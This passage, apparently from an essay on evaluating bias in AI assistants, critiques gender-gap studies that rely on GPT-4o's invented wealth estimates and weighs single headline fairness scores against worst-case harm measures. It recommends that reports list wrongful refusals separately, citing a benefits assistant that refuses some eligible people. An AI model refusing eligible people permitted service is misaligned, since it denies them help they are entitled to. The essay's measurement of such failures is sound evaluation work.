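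But comparing average wealth favors riskier advice. Suppose one saver is certain to retire with $1 million and another has an even chance of $700,000 or $1.4 million. The second saver's average is 5% higher. Under a common economic assumption about how people value money (logarithmic utility), the gamble is worth about $990,000, slightly less than the safe option. The advice to women could therefore be worse, or it could suit people who asked for less risk. The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the chatbot's advice.

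Money is an even less reliable measure when the model supplies the amounts. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to the same request for advice, paired with invented Indian profiles that varied by gender, caste, education and other traits. GPT-4o also estimated each person's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. When profiles varied by gender but gave no caste or district, it assigned men 60.1% more than women before the advice and 46.8% more afterwards.

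The advice seems to narrow the gap in relative terms, but *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that the gap in rupees grew from 99,300 to 123,300. Both figures are evidence of GPT-4o's assumptions about men and women, but they don't measure harm, because the people don't exist and the amounts are the model's estimates. Mahajan also found that women more often got advice about cautious saving and men about investment and business, which is closer to a difference in service.

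Mahajan reports that the gap after advice fell to 7.9% when the profile included a district, and concludes that location strongly affects the model's assumptions. But the paper's own averages don't support such a fall. Adding up the average wealth, income and savings in its descriptive table gives a gap of about 38% without a district and 47% with one.

Measuring a difference in the advice itself doesn't require invented amounts. SmarterArticles cites a 2026 discussion paper by the economists Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson, who found that 33 models recommended a share of stocks 1.8 percentage points higher for men on average. This is a smaller claim than one about a gap in lifetime wealth, but it depends on fewer assumptions.

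### Is one headline score useful?

An office choosing between two assistants and a regulator setting a pass mark both have to turn evidence into a decision. If they choose a single score in advance, it is harder for a developer to pick whichever of 22 metrics looks best, and easier to see whether a new version of a model is worse than the last. Pooling all the data also gives a precise estimate. OpenAI's null result on first names was convincing as an average because it used 100,000 requests, more than any single task could have provided.

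The main objection is that averages hide the cases that matter most. The average gap between groups can be zero even when a model gives dangerous advice to a few people in one group. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for scoring social harm in model outputs, is based on the view that worst-case failures drive such harm, and it summarizes harm with risk-sensitive statistics.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. A headline score works reasonably well for tracking one assistant over time if the task, groups and test stay the same. It is a poor basis for calling a general-purpose model fair, because there is little evidence that a model's bias on one task predicts its bias on another.

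A report that gives a headline score should also contain:

- the task, the population, the way the evaluators identified users' groups, and the versions of the model and the judge
- each group's score and number of cases, the direction of the gap, and an interval that allows for the choice of names, prompts and judges
- the types of error, with refusals listed separately, and the share of replies in each group that fall below an acceptable level
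- for quality scores, a comparison with human ratings within each group
- the harm that the evaluators expect from a gap, with any evidence that the score predicts it.

For the benefits assistant, such a report would show that the interval around the six-point accuracy gap includes zero and that the assistant wrongly refused the same share of eligible people in both groups. Someone who saw only the gap would probably assume that the assistant was more likely to refuse eligible people in group B.
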